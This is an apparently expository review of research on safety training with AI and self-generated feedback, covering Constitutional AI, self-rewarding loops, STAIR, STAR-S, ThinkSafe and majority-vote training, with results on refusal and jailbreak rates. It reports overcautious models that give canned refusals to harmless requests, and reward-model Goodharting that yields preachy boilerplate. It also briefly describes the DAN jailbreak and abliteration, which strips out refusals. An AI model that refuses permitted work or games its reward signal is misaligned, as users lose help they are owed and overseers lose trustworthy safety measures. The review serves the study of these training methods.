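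As reinforcement learning went on, the constitutional model became more harmless without losing much helpfulness. The harmlessness ratings of both human-feedback models fell late in training. The helpful-only model's rating probably fell because the model grew more willing to assist with dangerous tasks. Bai and colleagues suspect that the other model, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, was rated lower because it grew more evasive.

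The raters had been told to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. A model that gave more and more canned refusals would lose such comparisons, so this rating could fall without the model doing more harm.

A different measurement supports this explanation. Bai and colleagues trained a model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how harmful people would find a conversation, and used it to score replies to 64 red-team prompts. By this score, the model trained on both kinds of human label became less harmful during training, even as its harmlessness rating fell. Growing evasiveness would produce both changes. But Bai and colleagues did not report how many replies were evasive at each snapshot, so the explanation remains an inference.

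This is also a poor test of human against AI feedback because the instructions differed. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier period, when workers were asked only to choose the more harmless reply, and a canned refusal does well by that standard. The AI judge used principles that favored thoughtful and friendly replies, as did the final raters' instructions. Human labels collected under the new instructions might also have reduced evasiveness.

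### Why evasive refusals nearly disappeared

Bai and colleagues describe the constitutional model as "virtually never evasive". In their appendix, which shows replies to 16 sample prompts, the model trained on human labels gives a canned refusal to seven and the constitutional model to none. Most of the seven are not requests for anything dangerous. One is about the best career path for a woman, and another is about why prisons are full of Black and Brown people. The model trained on human labels was therefore over-refusing, at least on these prompts, which the constitutional model answered. Sixteen examples are too few to estimate a refusal rate for either model.

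The AI judge may not be the main reason the model was rarely evasive. The helpful-only model's revisions were rarely evasive, so the policy began reinforcement learning with little evasiveness to reinforce. The human helpfulness labels also rewarded answering. None of the judge's 16 principles mentions refusals, although several favor qualities that a canned refusal lacks. The experiment did not test these influences separately. A developer who copied only the AI judging could get a much more evasive model.

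### Overtraining and its remedies

With too much reinforcement learning, the constitutional model became overly harsh toward people who sent harmful prompts, or attached stock reassurance to most of its replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it correctly said no, then told the user that they were valued exactly as they are and offered to listen. Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it.

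A model's refusals can become accusatory or repetitive while it still refuses the same requests and resists the same attacks as before. Refusal rates and attack success rates would not show this kind of drift.

One remedy was to rewrite the principles. Three of the judge's 16 principles warn against replies that are, for example, preachy, accusatory or condescending. Sampling from many principles instead of reusing one also made the reward model's scores more robust.

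The other remedies changed the labels. In the main run, "soft" labels, which keep the judge's probabilities, worked much better than "hard" labels, which record only the response it preferred. Bai and colleagues think this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning, for example, that choices made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time.

Soft labels did not work for the judge that wrote out its reasoning. The reasoning usually named the better reply before the judge answered, so the probabilities ended up close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to its nearest end. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly, and 40–60% helped more, so they used that range.

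The arithmetic of reward models shows why such a severe limit can help. Suppose the label gives reply A a probability $t$ of being better than reply B. The reward model fits that label best when its scores for the two replies, $r_A$ and $r_B$, satisfy

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

This difference corresponds to the gap $d$ in the earlier drift calculation, where training with penalty strength $b$ multiplies the odds of the favored reply by $e^{d/b}$. The last column below gives that multiplier for $b = 1$.

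| Label for reply A | Difference in score | Odds of reply A multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.5 |

Clamping at 60% therefore reduces an overwhelming push toward the judge's choice to a mild one, which limits the damage when the judge assigns a high probability to the wrong choice. Real reward models generalize across many pairs, so the actual differences will not match the table exactly.

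Clamping turns labels of 0.65 and 0.99 both into 0.60, so the reward model can no longer distinguish a close call from an obvious one. Bai and colleagues clamped only the harmlessness labels, which probably gave the human helpfulness labels more influence over the reward, and some of the improvement may have come from that. They judged all of these remedies by reading replies, and did not report how often answers were harsh or boilerplate with and without each one.

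### Changing only the source of the labels

Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison of human and AI feedback. Their two harmlessness policies started from the same model and used the same conversations and training method. The main difference was whether people or a larger PaLM 2 model had labeled the pairs. The policy trained on AI labels had the higher harmless rate (88% against 76%), and the gap was about the same after adjusting for reply length (91% against 78%).

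The reward model trained on AI labels agreed with people on 69.7% of held-out pairs, compared with 72.1% for the one trained on human labels, so the advantage did not come from predicting human choices better. One possible explanation is that the AI judge favored refusals and deflections more consistently than people did, which would make the policy more harmless but lower the reward model's agreement with people. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

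The judge's instructions make the explanation plausible. The judge had to pick the more harmful reply, and the instructions included two worked examples. In one, a user asks how to embezzle money, and a reply that explains some methods is marked as more harmful than one that deflects by asking the user to explain more. Neither example shows an unnecessary refusal losing to a useful answer. The reward model for this task also learned only from harmlessness labels, whereas Bai and colleagues had mixed in helpfulness labels.

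The human raters could not correct for this, because they marked each reply only as harmless or harmful. Lee and colleagues chose that format because many replies were equally safe and so hard to rank. The format gives a canned refusal the same score as a thoughtful explanation, whereas the raters in Anthropic's experiment had instructions to tell them apart.

The comparison also does not test self-judgment, because Lee and colleagues used judges the same size as the policy only on summaries and helpful dialogue. Those judges included the policy's starting checkpoint.

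A model can also win more human comparisons while its replies get worse in absolute terms. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that basic RLAIF raised a policy's win rate in human comparisons but lowered the share of its replies that people found satisfactory by 4.58%. The paper attributes the drop to inaccurate AI labels on certain kinds of task. With more reliable labels for those tasks, satisfaction rose by 2.08%.

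### Replications with small models

Anthropic's main models were large for their time, and later teams asked whether the method works on models small enough for most researchers to train. An early attempt, Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), used Mistral 7B. The chat version wrote replies, critiques and revisions for Anthropic's red-team prompts. Hugging Face then trained the base version on a mix of the revisions and ordinary chat data, and then applied DPO.

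For the DPO stage, every revision counted as preferred and every original as rejected, without a judge comparing them. A needless revision of a good answer would therefore still have counted as preferred.

Hugging Face tested the results on ten red-team prompts, with and without a jailbreak called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which tells the model to play a character with no rules. The table shows how many of the ten replies avoided undesirable content.

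| Training | No jailbreak | DAN | DAN with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat data and DPO | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Revisions, no DPO | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Revisions and DPO | 10 | 5 | 7 |

The rewriting stage accounts for all of the visible improvement, but ten prompts can reveal only large effects. A model that handled three quarters of such prompts safely would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. Adding revisions to the training data did not appear to reduce general ability. It raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of ten, from about 6.25 to 6.38. Hugging Face suggests that some of this gain came from the chat model that wrote the revisions.

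The examples that showed the model how to revise its replies may have encouraged over-refusal. In one, a user asks for ideas for pranks on a boss, and the original reply includes some harmful suggestions, such as fake emails asking colleagues for money. The revised reply warns that pranks can cause harm and suggests none, although a list of harmless pranks would have answered the question.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, had more trouble with Llama 3-8B. The model criticized and revised its own replies, and Zhang trained it on about 10,000 of the revisions. For the comparison stage, GPT-4o chose between pairs of the model's replies, and Zhang used about 5,000 of those choices for DPO training. This stage was not self-judged, since GPT-4o is another developer's model.

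The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts, fell from 71% to 42%. Zhang does not specify who or what decided whether an attack succeeded. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because scores on the second turn of each conversation fell from 5.28 to 4.28. First-turn scores fell only from 6.84 to 6.63.

Some of the final model's replies also ended by repeating polite closing lines, such as an offer to answer further questions, in a loop. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revisions, which the model had learned to imitate. Zhang concludes that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models, but one run with flawed training data is weak evidence for that. Hugging Face reported no such collapse in Mistral 7B, which is slightly smaller, though it had mixed its revisions with a large amount of ordinary chat data, which may have protected the model.

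Zhang's example shows how both stages can teach a model not to answer. A user asks which bank robbers were the most effective and got away with it. Llama first replies with a list that begins with John Dillinger. It then writes a critique that identifies no offensive content but faults the question for glorifying crime, and its revision replaces the list with remarks on how serious robbery is. In the comparison stage, GPT-4o prefers a refusal to provide any information over a reply that discusses the topic while warning against celebrating robbers. The principle it was given covered only toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, so its instructions did not penalize evasion.

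### When self-critique fails

Both replications relied on a small model's ability to find faults in its own replies. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Phan, 2025) tested that ability without any training. The researchers took four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and suppressed their refusals with abliteration, which removes one direction from a model's internal activity. Each model answered 90 harmful prompts from HarmBench, then criticized and revised its answers.

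The two models built on Llama improved the most, especially a version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before it answers. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify their answers as harmful. Some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer, which could have made it more dangerous. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but kept the harmful content and added warnings. Training on such revisions would teach a model to comply with harmful requests and add a disclaimer, and judges disagree most about this kind of reply.

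Qwen's results suggest that the form of the question matters. After abliteration, its accuracy at deciding whether everyday actions were wrong fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and it almost always answered that they were not wrong. It still got between 68% and 88% of multiple-choice questions right in each category of a safety test. A small model might therefore be a usable judge in Constitutional AI's comparison stage, which is multiple choice, even if it is a poor critic in the rewriting stage, which needs open-ended criticism. Abliteration could have caused some of these failures, so unmodified models may do better.

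Self-critique can also wrongly flag harmless replies. Chacón Menke and Phan found this while writing their prompts, and had to tell the critic to recommend refusing only "if necessary". They give no rate for these false alarms, and could not have measured one in the main test because every prompt in it was harmful.

### No test of over-refusal

None of these experiments used a dedicated test of over-refusal. No standard test existed for the 2022 work, but XSTest appeared in 2023, before any of the small-model studies. Helpfulness ratings and MT-Bench scores are weak substitutes. A model that refused ordinary questions would do poorly on both, but one that refused every shopkeeper's question about shoplifting could still do well.

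A recent retraining leaves the same gap, because its evaluation measured how well replies follow given principles, not how often the models refuse. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied Constitutional AI to Olmo 3 7B as a baseline for a new method, which trains a model to criticize and revise each reply according to whatever principles it receives at the time. On principles absent from training, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the new method's replies to the baseline's about 77% of the time. This comparison favors the new method, since Constitutional AI teaches a fixed set of principles and was not designed to adapt to others.

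Bell and colleagues counted refusals for their own method, but their published breakdown does not include the constitutional model. Across five models, their method produced 3,179 refusals, nearly the same as the 3,224 from the untrained models given the same principles. But the share of refusals that were blunt, with no explanation or alternative, fell from 18.1% to 7.5%. Training can make refusals much less evasive with little change in how often they occur, so the near absence of evasive replies in Anthropic's experiment is not evidence of low over-refusal.

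## Self-rewarding language models and their safety versions

Constitutional AI used its judge only before reinforcement learning began. In 2024, researchers at Meta and New York University introduced self-rewarding training, which uses the same network as judge and policy, so the judge changes during training. They designed it to improve general helpfulness. Later teams adapted it to safety, but in some of their versions the model writes its own training replies and something else judges them.

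### How the loop works

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, which had been pretrained only to predict text, on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset of human-written conversations. One set had 3,200 instructions with highly ranked replies. The other had 1,630 examples of judging, each with an instruction, a reply, a brief justification and a score out of five. A version of the model trained only on the first set wrote the justifications and scores, and the researchers kept those whose scores ranked the replies in the same order as people had.

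This fine-tuning counts as the first iteration. Each later iteration has four steps:

1. A model writes new instructions in the style of the Open Assistant ones.
2. The current policy writes four replies to each instruction.
3. The same policy scores every reply from 0 to 5 against a written rubric, three times over, and the average becomes the reply's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies become a preference pair, unless they tie, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs.

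The updated policy then writes and scores the replies for the next iteration.

Two outside models had smaller roles. In the main runs, a fixed Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the new instructions, and Claude 2 compared checkpoints to help decide when to stop training. The first iteration was ordinary fine-tuning, so the experiment included only two rounds of self-judged training. The second iteration used 3,964 pairs and the third used 6,942.

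### Gains in answering and judging

The model improved at both writing replies and judging them. GPT-4 determined the win rates and MT-Bench scores in the table. The last column shows the share of reply pairs that the model ranked in the same order as people did.

| Iteration | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fine-tuning only) | 9.9% | 6.78 | 78.7% |
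| 2 | 15.4% | 7.01 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 7.25 | 81.7% |

Yuan and colleagues also rated replies to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and found the same trend. Some of the gain may come from length, because the length of the average reply more than doubled between the first and third iterations, and judges tend to score longer replies higher.

Most of the improvement in judging came before the loop started. Without the judging examples, the model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. Adding those examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two self-judged rounds added another 3.0. The wording of the rubric had a larger effect. With a different five-point prompt, the model without the judging examples agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs.

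### What the rubric gives a refusal

The rubric has five criteria worth one point each, and none of them mentions harm. A reply earns one point for relevant information, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth point is for a direct, comprehensive answer written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth is for expert quality with nothing extraneous.

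Read literally, the rubric gives a canned refusal zero points. A refusal might earn one point if it explains the danger and two if it also suggests safe alternatives. A complete answer earns four or five, whether the user wants to catch shoplifters or to shoplift. The rubric should therefore reduce over-refusal, but also make the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

The second effect depends on how often the four replies to a harmful request include both a refusal and an answer. If the policy refuses with probability $r$ each time, the chance of such a mixture is

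$$1 - r^4 - (1-r)^4.$$

When a policy that refuses half the time gives four replies to each harmful request, 87.5% of requests receive both refusals and harmful answers. This share falls to 19% at a refusal rate of 95%, and to 4% at 99%. A single harmful answer among the four would get the highest score and become the preferred reply. As in the earlier drift calculations, models that refuse about half the time are therefore the most exposed.

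It is unknown whether this happened. A safety-trained chat model wrote the instructions to imitate ordinary ones, so probably few of them were harmful. The judge may also have departed from the rubric, since many general-purpose judges give higher scores to replies that open with an apology.

Yuan and colleagues did not evaluate safety and listed it as future work. They proposed using the same judging procedure specifically for safety, and suggested that because the models became better judges over the iterations, later models might catch safety problems that earlier ones missed. But they measured this improvement by how well the models ranked replies to general instructions, and it may not carry over to deciding when to refuse.

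### A later safety test

*STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the safety of self-rewarding training as a baseline in another experiment. It ran three iterations of the training on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, using harmful, jailbreak and ordinary prompts. It measured jailbreak resistance with StrongREJECT, in which GPT-4o rates how much a reply helps with a harmful request. The scores below are averages over two kinds of attack and run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer models. The refusal rates are for XSTest's unsafe prompts and include partial refusals.

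| Model | Jailbreak resistance | Refusal of unsafe prompts | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 0.41 | 88.0% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 0.46 | 99.0% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2 7B, before | 0.38 | 72.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2 7B, after | 0.51 | 96.0% | 14.7% |

Both models refused many more plainly harmful requests, the opposite of what the original rubric would encourage. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' existing habit of refusing directly, and say that these refusals failed to generalize to jailbreaks. A different rubric for the baseline could also explain the increase. The paper gives a safety-rating prompt for its own method but does not specify which prompt scored the baseline's replies. If the same prompt was used, the baseline tested self-rewarding with a safety score.

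The comparison also leaves out XSTest's harmless prompts and gives no results for individual iterations. Qwen's lower win rate could equally mean that it refuses more ordinary requests or that its answers are worse.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes a looser version of self-rewarding. The model writes one answer per prompt, scores it from 0 to 5, and trains on the answer with its score attached. It does not train on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, so the procedure does not directly test the 2024 loop.

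### Writing refusals and judging them

A model can write its own refusals without judging them. The writer shapes the refusals in the training data, and the judge determines which replies the model learns from.

Three other projects have the model write its own refusals but do not let it judge them: *STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), and *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili.

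| Method | Who writes the replies | Who scores or filters them | Does the judge change? | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | Current policy | Current policy | Yes | 2, after fine-tuning |
| STAIR | Current policy | Current policy, plus a keyword rule | Yes | 3, after fine-tuning |
| STAR-S | Current policy, with safety rules in its prompt | WildGuard | No | 3 |
| ThinkSafe | Frozen starting model, with an instruction to refuse harmful requests | Llama Guard 3 | No | 1 |
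| Index (safety pairs) | Fine-tuned model, with an instruction to refuse | No judge described | – | 1 |

Of the safety methods, only STAIR is self-judged training in the strict sense.

### How STAIR scores a refusal

STAIR trains a model to reason about the risks of a request before answering. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on step-by-step reasoning and answers that GPT-4o wrote for nearly 20,000 prompts, then began the self-judged loop.

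In each iteration, the policy explores a tree of possible lines of reasoning, sampling up to four continuations at a step. It then rates the final answers for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and as safe or unsafe. After rescaling both ratings to run from −1 to 1, the reward is

$$R = 2S + S \cdot H,$$

where $S$ is safety and $H$ is helpfulness. The search passes each reward back to the steps that led to the answer. Pairs of alternative next steps with clearly different values then become the training data for DPO.

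The formula ensures that every safe answer scores above every unsafe one, and that an unsafe answer scores lower the more helpful it is. But under the safety prompt, the judge must label any reply to a harmful request unsafe unless it directly refuses, so the reward depends on whether the judge considers the request harmful. The table assumes that a flat refusal gets the lowest helpfulness rating and a full answer the highest.

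| Reply | Judge reads the request as harmless | Judge reads the request as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | +1 | +1 |
| Full answer | +3 | −3 |

When the shopkeeper asks about shoplifting methods, a judge that reads the request correctly scores the answer two points above the refusal, while one that mistakes the shopkeeper for a thief scores it four points below. If the judge misreads the request a fraction $m$ of the time, the answer's average reward is $3 - 6m$, which falls below the refusal's reward of 1 once $m$ exceeds one third. The loop can therefore teach the model to refuse a harmless request even when its judge reads that request correctly most of the time. On a harmful request, answering earns a higher average reward than refusing only if the judge misreads the request more than two thirds of the time.

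This bias toward caution follows from the decision to put safety first, and it may be a reasonable tradeoff for resisting jailbreaks. It also means that if the judge detects harmful intent, a reply that gives safe advice instead of refusing counts as unsafe. Bai and colleagues had wanted models to engage with such requests, while Zhang and colleagues wanted clear refusals with at most one sentence beyond a brief apology.

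To score refusals more accurately, the researchers supplemented the policy's ratings with a rule based on the reply's length and whether it contains the word "sorry". Unlike those ratings, the rule could not drift, but it directly rewards the wording of a refusal.

### STAIR's results by iteration

Jailbreak resistance rose in every iteration. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o scoring the jailbreak test and GPT-4 identifying refusals.

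| Stage | Jailbreak resistance | Refusal of unsafe XSTest prompts | Refusal of toxic WildChat prompts | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.41 | 88.0% | 47.9% | 25.6% |
| After GPT-4o's examples | 0.65 | 85.5% | 50.7% | 31.2% |
| Iteration 1 | 0.70 | 94.0% | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Iteration 2 | 0.80 | 96.5% | 68.9% | 36.2% |
| Iteration 3 | 0.88 | 99.0% | 69.9% | 38.7% |

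About half of the gain in jailbreak resistance came from GPT-4o's examples, before the model judged anything. For Qwen2 7B, the share was about three quarters. Its resistance rose from 0.38 to 0.74 with the examples, and then to 0.85 over the three iterations.

The training prompts also changed between iterations. The first iteration had no jailbreak prompts, the second had 1,000 and the third had 2,000, all from an existing collection rather than from an attacker trained alongside the model. Some of the later improvement could come from training on jailbreak prompts. Repeating the loop also seems to have helped. When Zhang and colleagues used all the prompts in a single iteration, jailbreak resistance reached 0.73, compared with 0.88 after three iterations.

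That comparison does not separate better writing from better judging. Another experiment, in which the researchers had the model write four replies and keep the one it scored highest, gives a hint about judging. This raised jailbreak resistance from 0.65 to 0.67 before the loop and from 0.70 to 0.74 after one iteration. The model may have become better at spotting unsafe replies, as Yuan and colleagues had conjectured, or its replies may have varied more, giving it a wider choice.

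Zhang and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so they did not measure over-refusal. The rising win rate makes it unlikely that the model began refusing most prompts, but win rates, like MT-Bench scores, are a weak substitute for a test of over-refusal.

InfoFlow, a privacy test, provides weak evidence of a drawback. The paper attributes another method's very low score on this test partly to refusals of harmless privacy questions. With STAIR, Llama's score rose from 0.79 to 0.80 in the first iteration, then fell to 0.77 and 0.74. Qwen's score also ended lower than before the loop, although both models still scored higher than before any training. More frequent refusals could explain the late decline, but so could other changes in the models' answers.

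### Filtering with a fixed model

STAR-S also repeats its loop, but the policy does not judge its own answers. The current policy answers 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, and its instructions include five safety rules and five general rules about being helpful. Wu and colleagues often start the policy's reasoning with a passage that could lead to a harmful answer, so that the policy learns to correct itself. If it still fails to refuse a harmful request, they try again with a hint that the request "must be rejected".

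The researchers then use WildGuard to drop any reply that fails to refuse a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The dataset's labels determine which requests are harmful, so neither the policy nor WildGuard decides whether refusing was right. WildGuard only has to recognize refusals, which is easier, but a reply that apologizes and then complies might still get through.

Each round fine-tunes the original model again instead of the previous round's model. This prevents the compounding in the earlier odds calculation, where every round starts from shifted weights. Drift can still carry over through the training data, because the latest model writes the next batch.

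Wu and colleagues ran three rounds on two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models, and most of their results are for the second-round model. The table compares that model with a simpler baseline, fine-tuned on data that the starting model generated under the same rules. Attack success is the average share of harmful replies across six jailbreak benchmarks, according to a separate judge, MD-Judge. Over-refusal is the average refusal rate on XSTest and a similar test, OKTest, with GPT-4.1 mini identifying the refusals.

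| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, before | 78.1% | 12.9% |
| Simple fine-tuning | 18.9% | 11.6% |
| STAR-S, round 2 | 6.4% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 79.2% | 6.0% |
| Simple fine-tuning | 12.6% | 14.0% |
| STAR-S, round 2 | 4.2% | 14.1% |

Over-refusal more than doubled for Qwen3, but the simple baseline showed the same increase, so learning the safety rules probably caused it. Repeating the loop had added nothing measurable by the second round. The wording of the rules also affected over-refusal, which was 15.9% for the DeepSeek model and 18.7% for Qwen3 without the five general rules, with almost no change in attack success.

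The safety score kept rising through the third round, but Wu and colleagues report over-refusal results only for the second, so it is unclear whether the third round made the models refuse more harmless requests. They say they limited the number of rounds to avoid model collapse, the deterioration that can follow from too much training on a model's own output.

ThinkSafe uses just one round of training. A frozen copy of the starting model receives harmful prompts with a note that they are harmful and should be refused, and harmless prompts without a note. Llama Guard 3 removes the replies it classifies as unsafe, and the starting model then trains on the rest.

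The instruction to refuse was essential. Lee, Park and colleagues also tried sampling five replies without it and keeping a prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time would pass this filter only 3% of the time ($0.5^5$), so the training data came mostly from prompts that the model already handled well. On Qwen3-8B, this version did not improve the average of three harm rates and over-refusal.

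With the instruction, the share of Qwen3-8B's HarmBench replies that were harmful fell from 35.1% to 9.1%. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. It also rose in five of the other six models, by two to five prompts out of 250. Each increase is small enough to be chance, but increases in six of the seven models suggest a slight real effect. The harm figures deserve more caution, because Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and graded the HarmBench replies. WildGuard, which had no part in the training, measured over-refusal.

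Unlike STAR-S, ThinkSafe does not remove refusals of harmless prompts, because the guard classifies them as safe. This barely raises the share of refusals in the training data as long as the guard also accepts most answers. If a model refuses 5% of harmless prompts and the guard accepts 95% of all its replies to them, including every refusal, refusals make up 5.3% of the accepted replies. If the trained model's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by more than this, most of the rise would have to come from training on harmful prompts, where the model learns a habit of refusing that spreads to similar-looking requests.

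### Human-written and self-written refusals

Bilibili's developers compared human-written and self-written refusals when they trained Index-1.9B-Chat with DPO. In one version, the preferred reply to an unsafe request came from a collection of human-written refusals, and in the other, the model wrote it after being instructed to refuse. Li and colleagues report that the human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities learned earlier. The self-written refusals did neither, so the developers adopted them. The report gives no figures for either effect.

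Its explanation is that the human refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model gave their wording low probability. The effect on training is easiest to see when a model learns by imitating text. If the model gives the next token a probability $p$, the update pushes up that token's raw score in proportion to $1-p$. Unfamiliar text therefore causes larger changes than familiar text, and these can affect other behavior.

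Lee, Park and colleagues measured this difference for Qwen3-1.7B. ThinkSafe's self-written safety data had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a dataset written by a larger model and unrelated to STAR-S. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.14, so the push per token is roughly 0.35 for ThinkSafe and 0.86 for STAR-1. After training, over-refusal was 2.0% with ThinkSafe and 10.8% with STAR-1.

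They also prove a related result. Let $p$ now be the model's original distribution over replies to a prompt, and $\alpha$ the share of those replies that the guard accepts. For any other distribution $r$ made up only of accepted replies,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+}),$$

where $p^{+}$ is the model's own distribution after removing the replies that the guard rejects. The first term is the unavoidable cost of satisfying the guard. The second is zero only when the training replies follow the model's own distribution, so replies from a person or another model usually add to the distance. Telling the model to refuse also changes its distribution, however, so ThinkSafe's refusals are closer to the original model than a teacher's only under certain conditions.

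Bilibili's published example suggests another explanation. The question is how to create a harmful computer virus. The human-written refusal consists of an apology, a statement that the model cannot answer for now, and an invitation to ask another question. The self-written refusal explains what viruses do, notes that making them is illegal, and suggests ways to protect a computer. The human-written refusal would fit any request, so a model could easily learn to use it everywhere, whereas the self-written one is specific to viruses. If the rest of the data looks like this, the comparison tests generic refusals against specific ones as much as it tests human authors against the model.

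The results for DirectRefusal, one of the methods Lee, Park and colleagues used for comparison, fit both explanations. DirectRefusal trains a reasoning model on existing refusals with the same line of thought inserted before each one.

| Qwen3 size | Harmful replies, ThinkSafe | Harmful replies, DirectRefusal | Over-refusal, ThinkSafe | Over-refusal, DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 6.4% | 83.6% |
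| 1.7B | 28.7% | 38.5% | 2.0% | 61.6% |
| 4B | 9.6% | 33.1% | 2.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B | 9.1% | 24.4% | 1.2% | 37.6% |

For the smallest model, the two methods gave nearly the same rate of harmful replies on HarmBench, but DirectRefusal made it refuse 13 times as many harmless questions. The methods also used different training data and objectives, so the gap cannot be attributed to authorship alone.

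Training on replies written by another model does not always increase refusals. SafeChain trains models on reasoning and answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and over-refusal stayed at 2% or below for all four Qwen3 sizes. However, the share of harmful replies from Qwen3-4B on StrongREJECT rose from 8.3% to 41.2%. Wu and colleagues also had larger models write training data under the STAR-S rules, and attack success fell to between 7% and 13%, nearly as low as with self-written data. They did not report how often the models trained on this data refused harmless requests.

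## Training on the model's own majority vote

In majority-vote training, the model answers each question many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and training rewards the replies that agree with it. No judge checks whether a reply is good, whereas STAR-S and ThinkSafe both used a separate guard model to filter replies before training. The score comes entirely from the model being trained, and it changes as the way the model answers changes.

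### From votes to rewards

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the basic loop of training a model on its own majority vote. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this loop to test questions without using their answers, and calls the method test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts their final answers and finds the most frequent one. Solutions with that answer earn a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and GRPO updates the model on 32 of the 64. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%.

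The method suits mathematics because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can win the vote even if the model reaches it less than half the time. A vote on whether to refuse lacks this advantage. The most common reply to a request for burglary advice shows only how the model usually responds, whether or not that response is right.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) shows that full optimization on a vote multiplies the odds of the majority reply by $e^{1/b}$, where $b$ is the strength of the KL penalty. This is the earlier drift formula with a reward gap of 1, but the gap now favors whichever reply won the vote. Suppose every reply counts as either a refusal or an answer, $b$ is 2, and developers update the reference model each round. Each round then multiplies the odds of the majority reply by about 1.65.

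| Round | Refusal rate, starting at 60% | Refusal rate, starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 71% | 29% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 87% | 13% |

Training on a majority vote moves the refusal rate for each request away from 50%, whereas a biased judge moves the rate for every request in the same direction. The changes from voting can cancel out in the average. If a model refuses half of its borderline requests 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, three rounds of training raise the first rate and lower the second, but the overall refusal rate stays at 50%.

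### Mathematics, jailbreaks and harmless instructions

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) measured how this training affects jailbreak resistance in five instruction-tuned models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and three from Llama 3 and 3.2, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) for 250 steps, with 64 votes per prompt. In other runs, they mixed in jailbreak prompts or harmless instructions. Llama Guard 3, which was not used in the training, classified replies as harmful or not.

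The table shows attack success on JailbreakV-28k, one of three jailbreak collections in the study. The jailbreaks in the training mix came from the same collection, but the test prompts were held out.

| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With jailbreaks | With harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% | 24% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama 1B | 9% | 7% | 2% | 22% |
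| Llama 3B | 5% | 4% | 1% | 20% (from 4%) |
| Llama 8B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Training on mathematics alone changed attack success by six points or less in 14 of 15 cases across the five models and three collections. The exception was Llama 3B on WildJailbreak, where attack success fell from 35% to 5%.

Mixing jailbreak prompts into the training data usually lowered attack success, in one case from 41% to 3% for Qwen 0.5B on WildJailbreak. The clear exception was Qwen 1.5B on Llama Artifacts, a set of prompts tuned to break Llama 3 8B. The model complied with 82% of these prompts before training and 94% after. Khattar and colleagues call the two outcomes safety amplification and harmfulness amplification, and conclude that the vote strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

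Some of the smaller changes are hard to interpret. The attack success rate against Llama 3B on WildJailbreak fell to 16% when the training data included jailbreaks, but it fell further with mathematics alone, so the jailbreaks may not have caused the drop. Starting rates also varied between experiments (Llama 1B began at 0% on Llama Artifacts in one and 18% in another), so a change of a few points means little.

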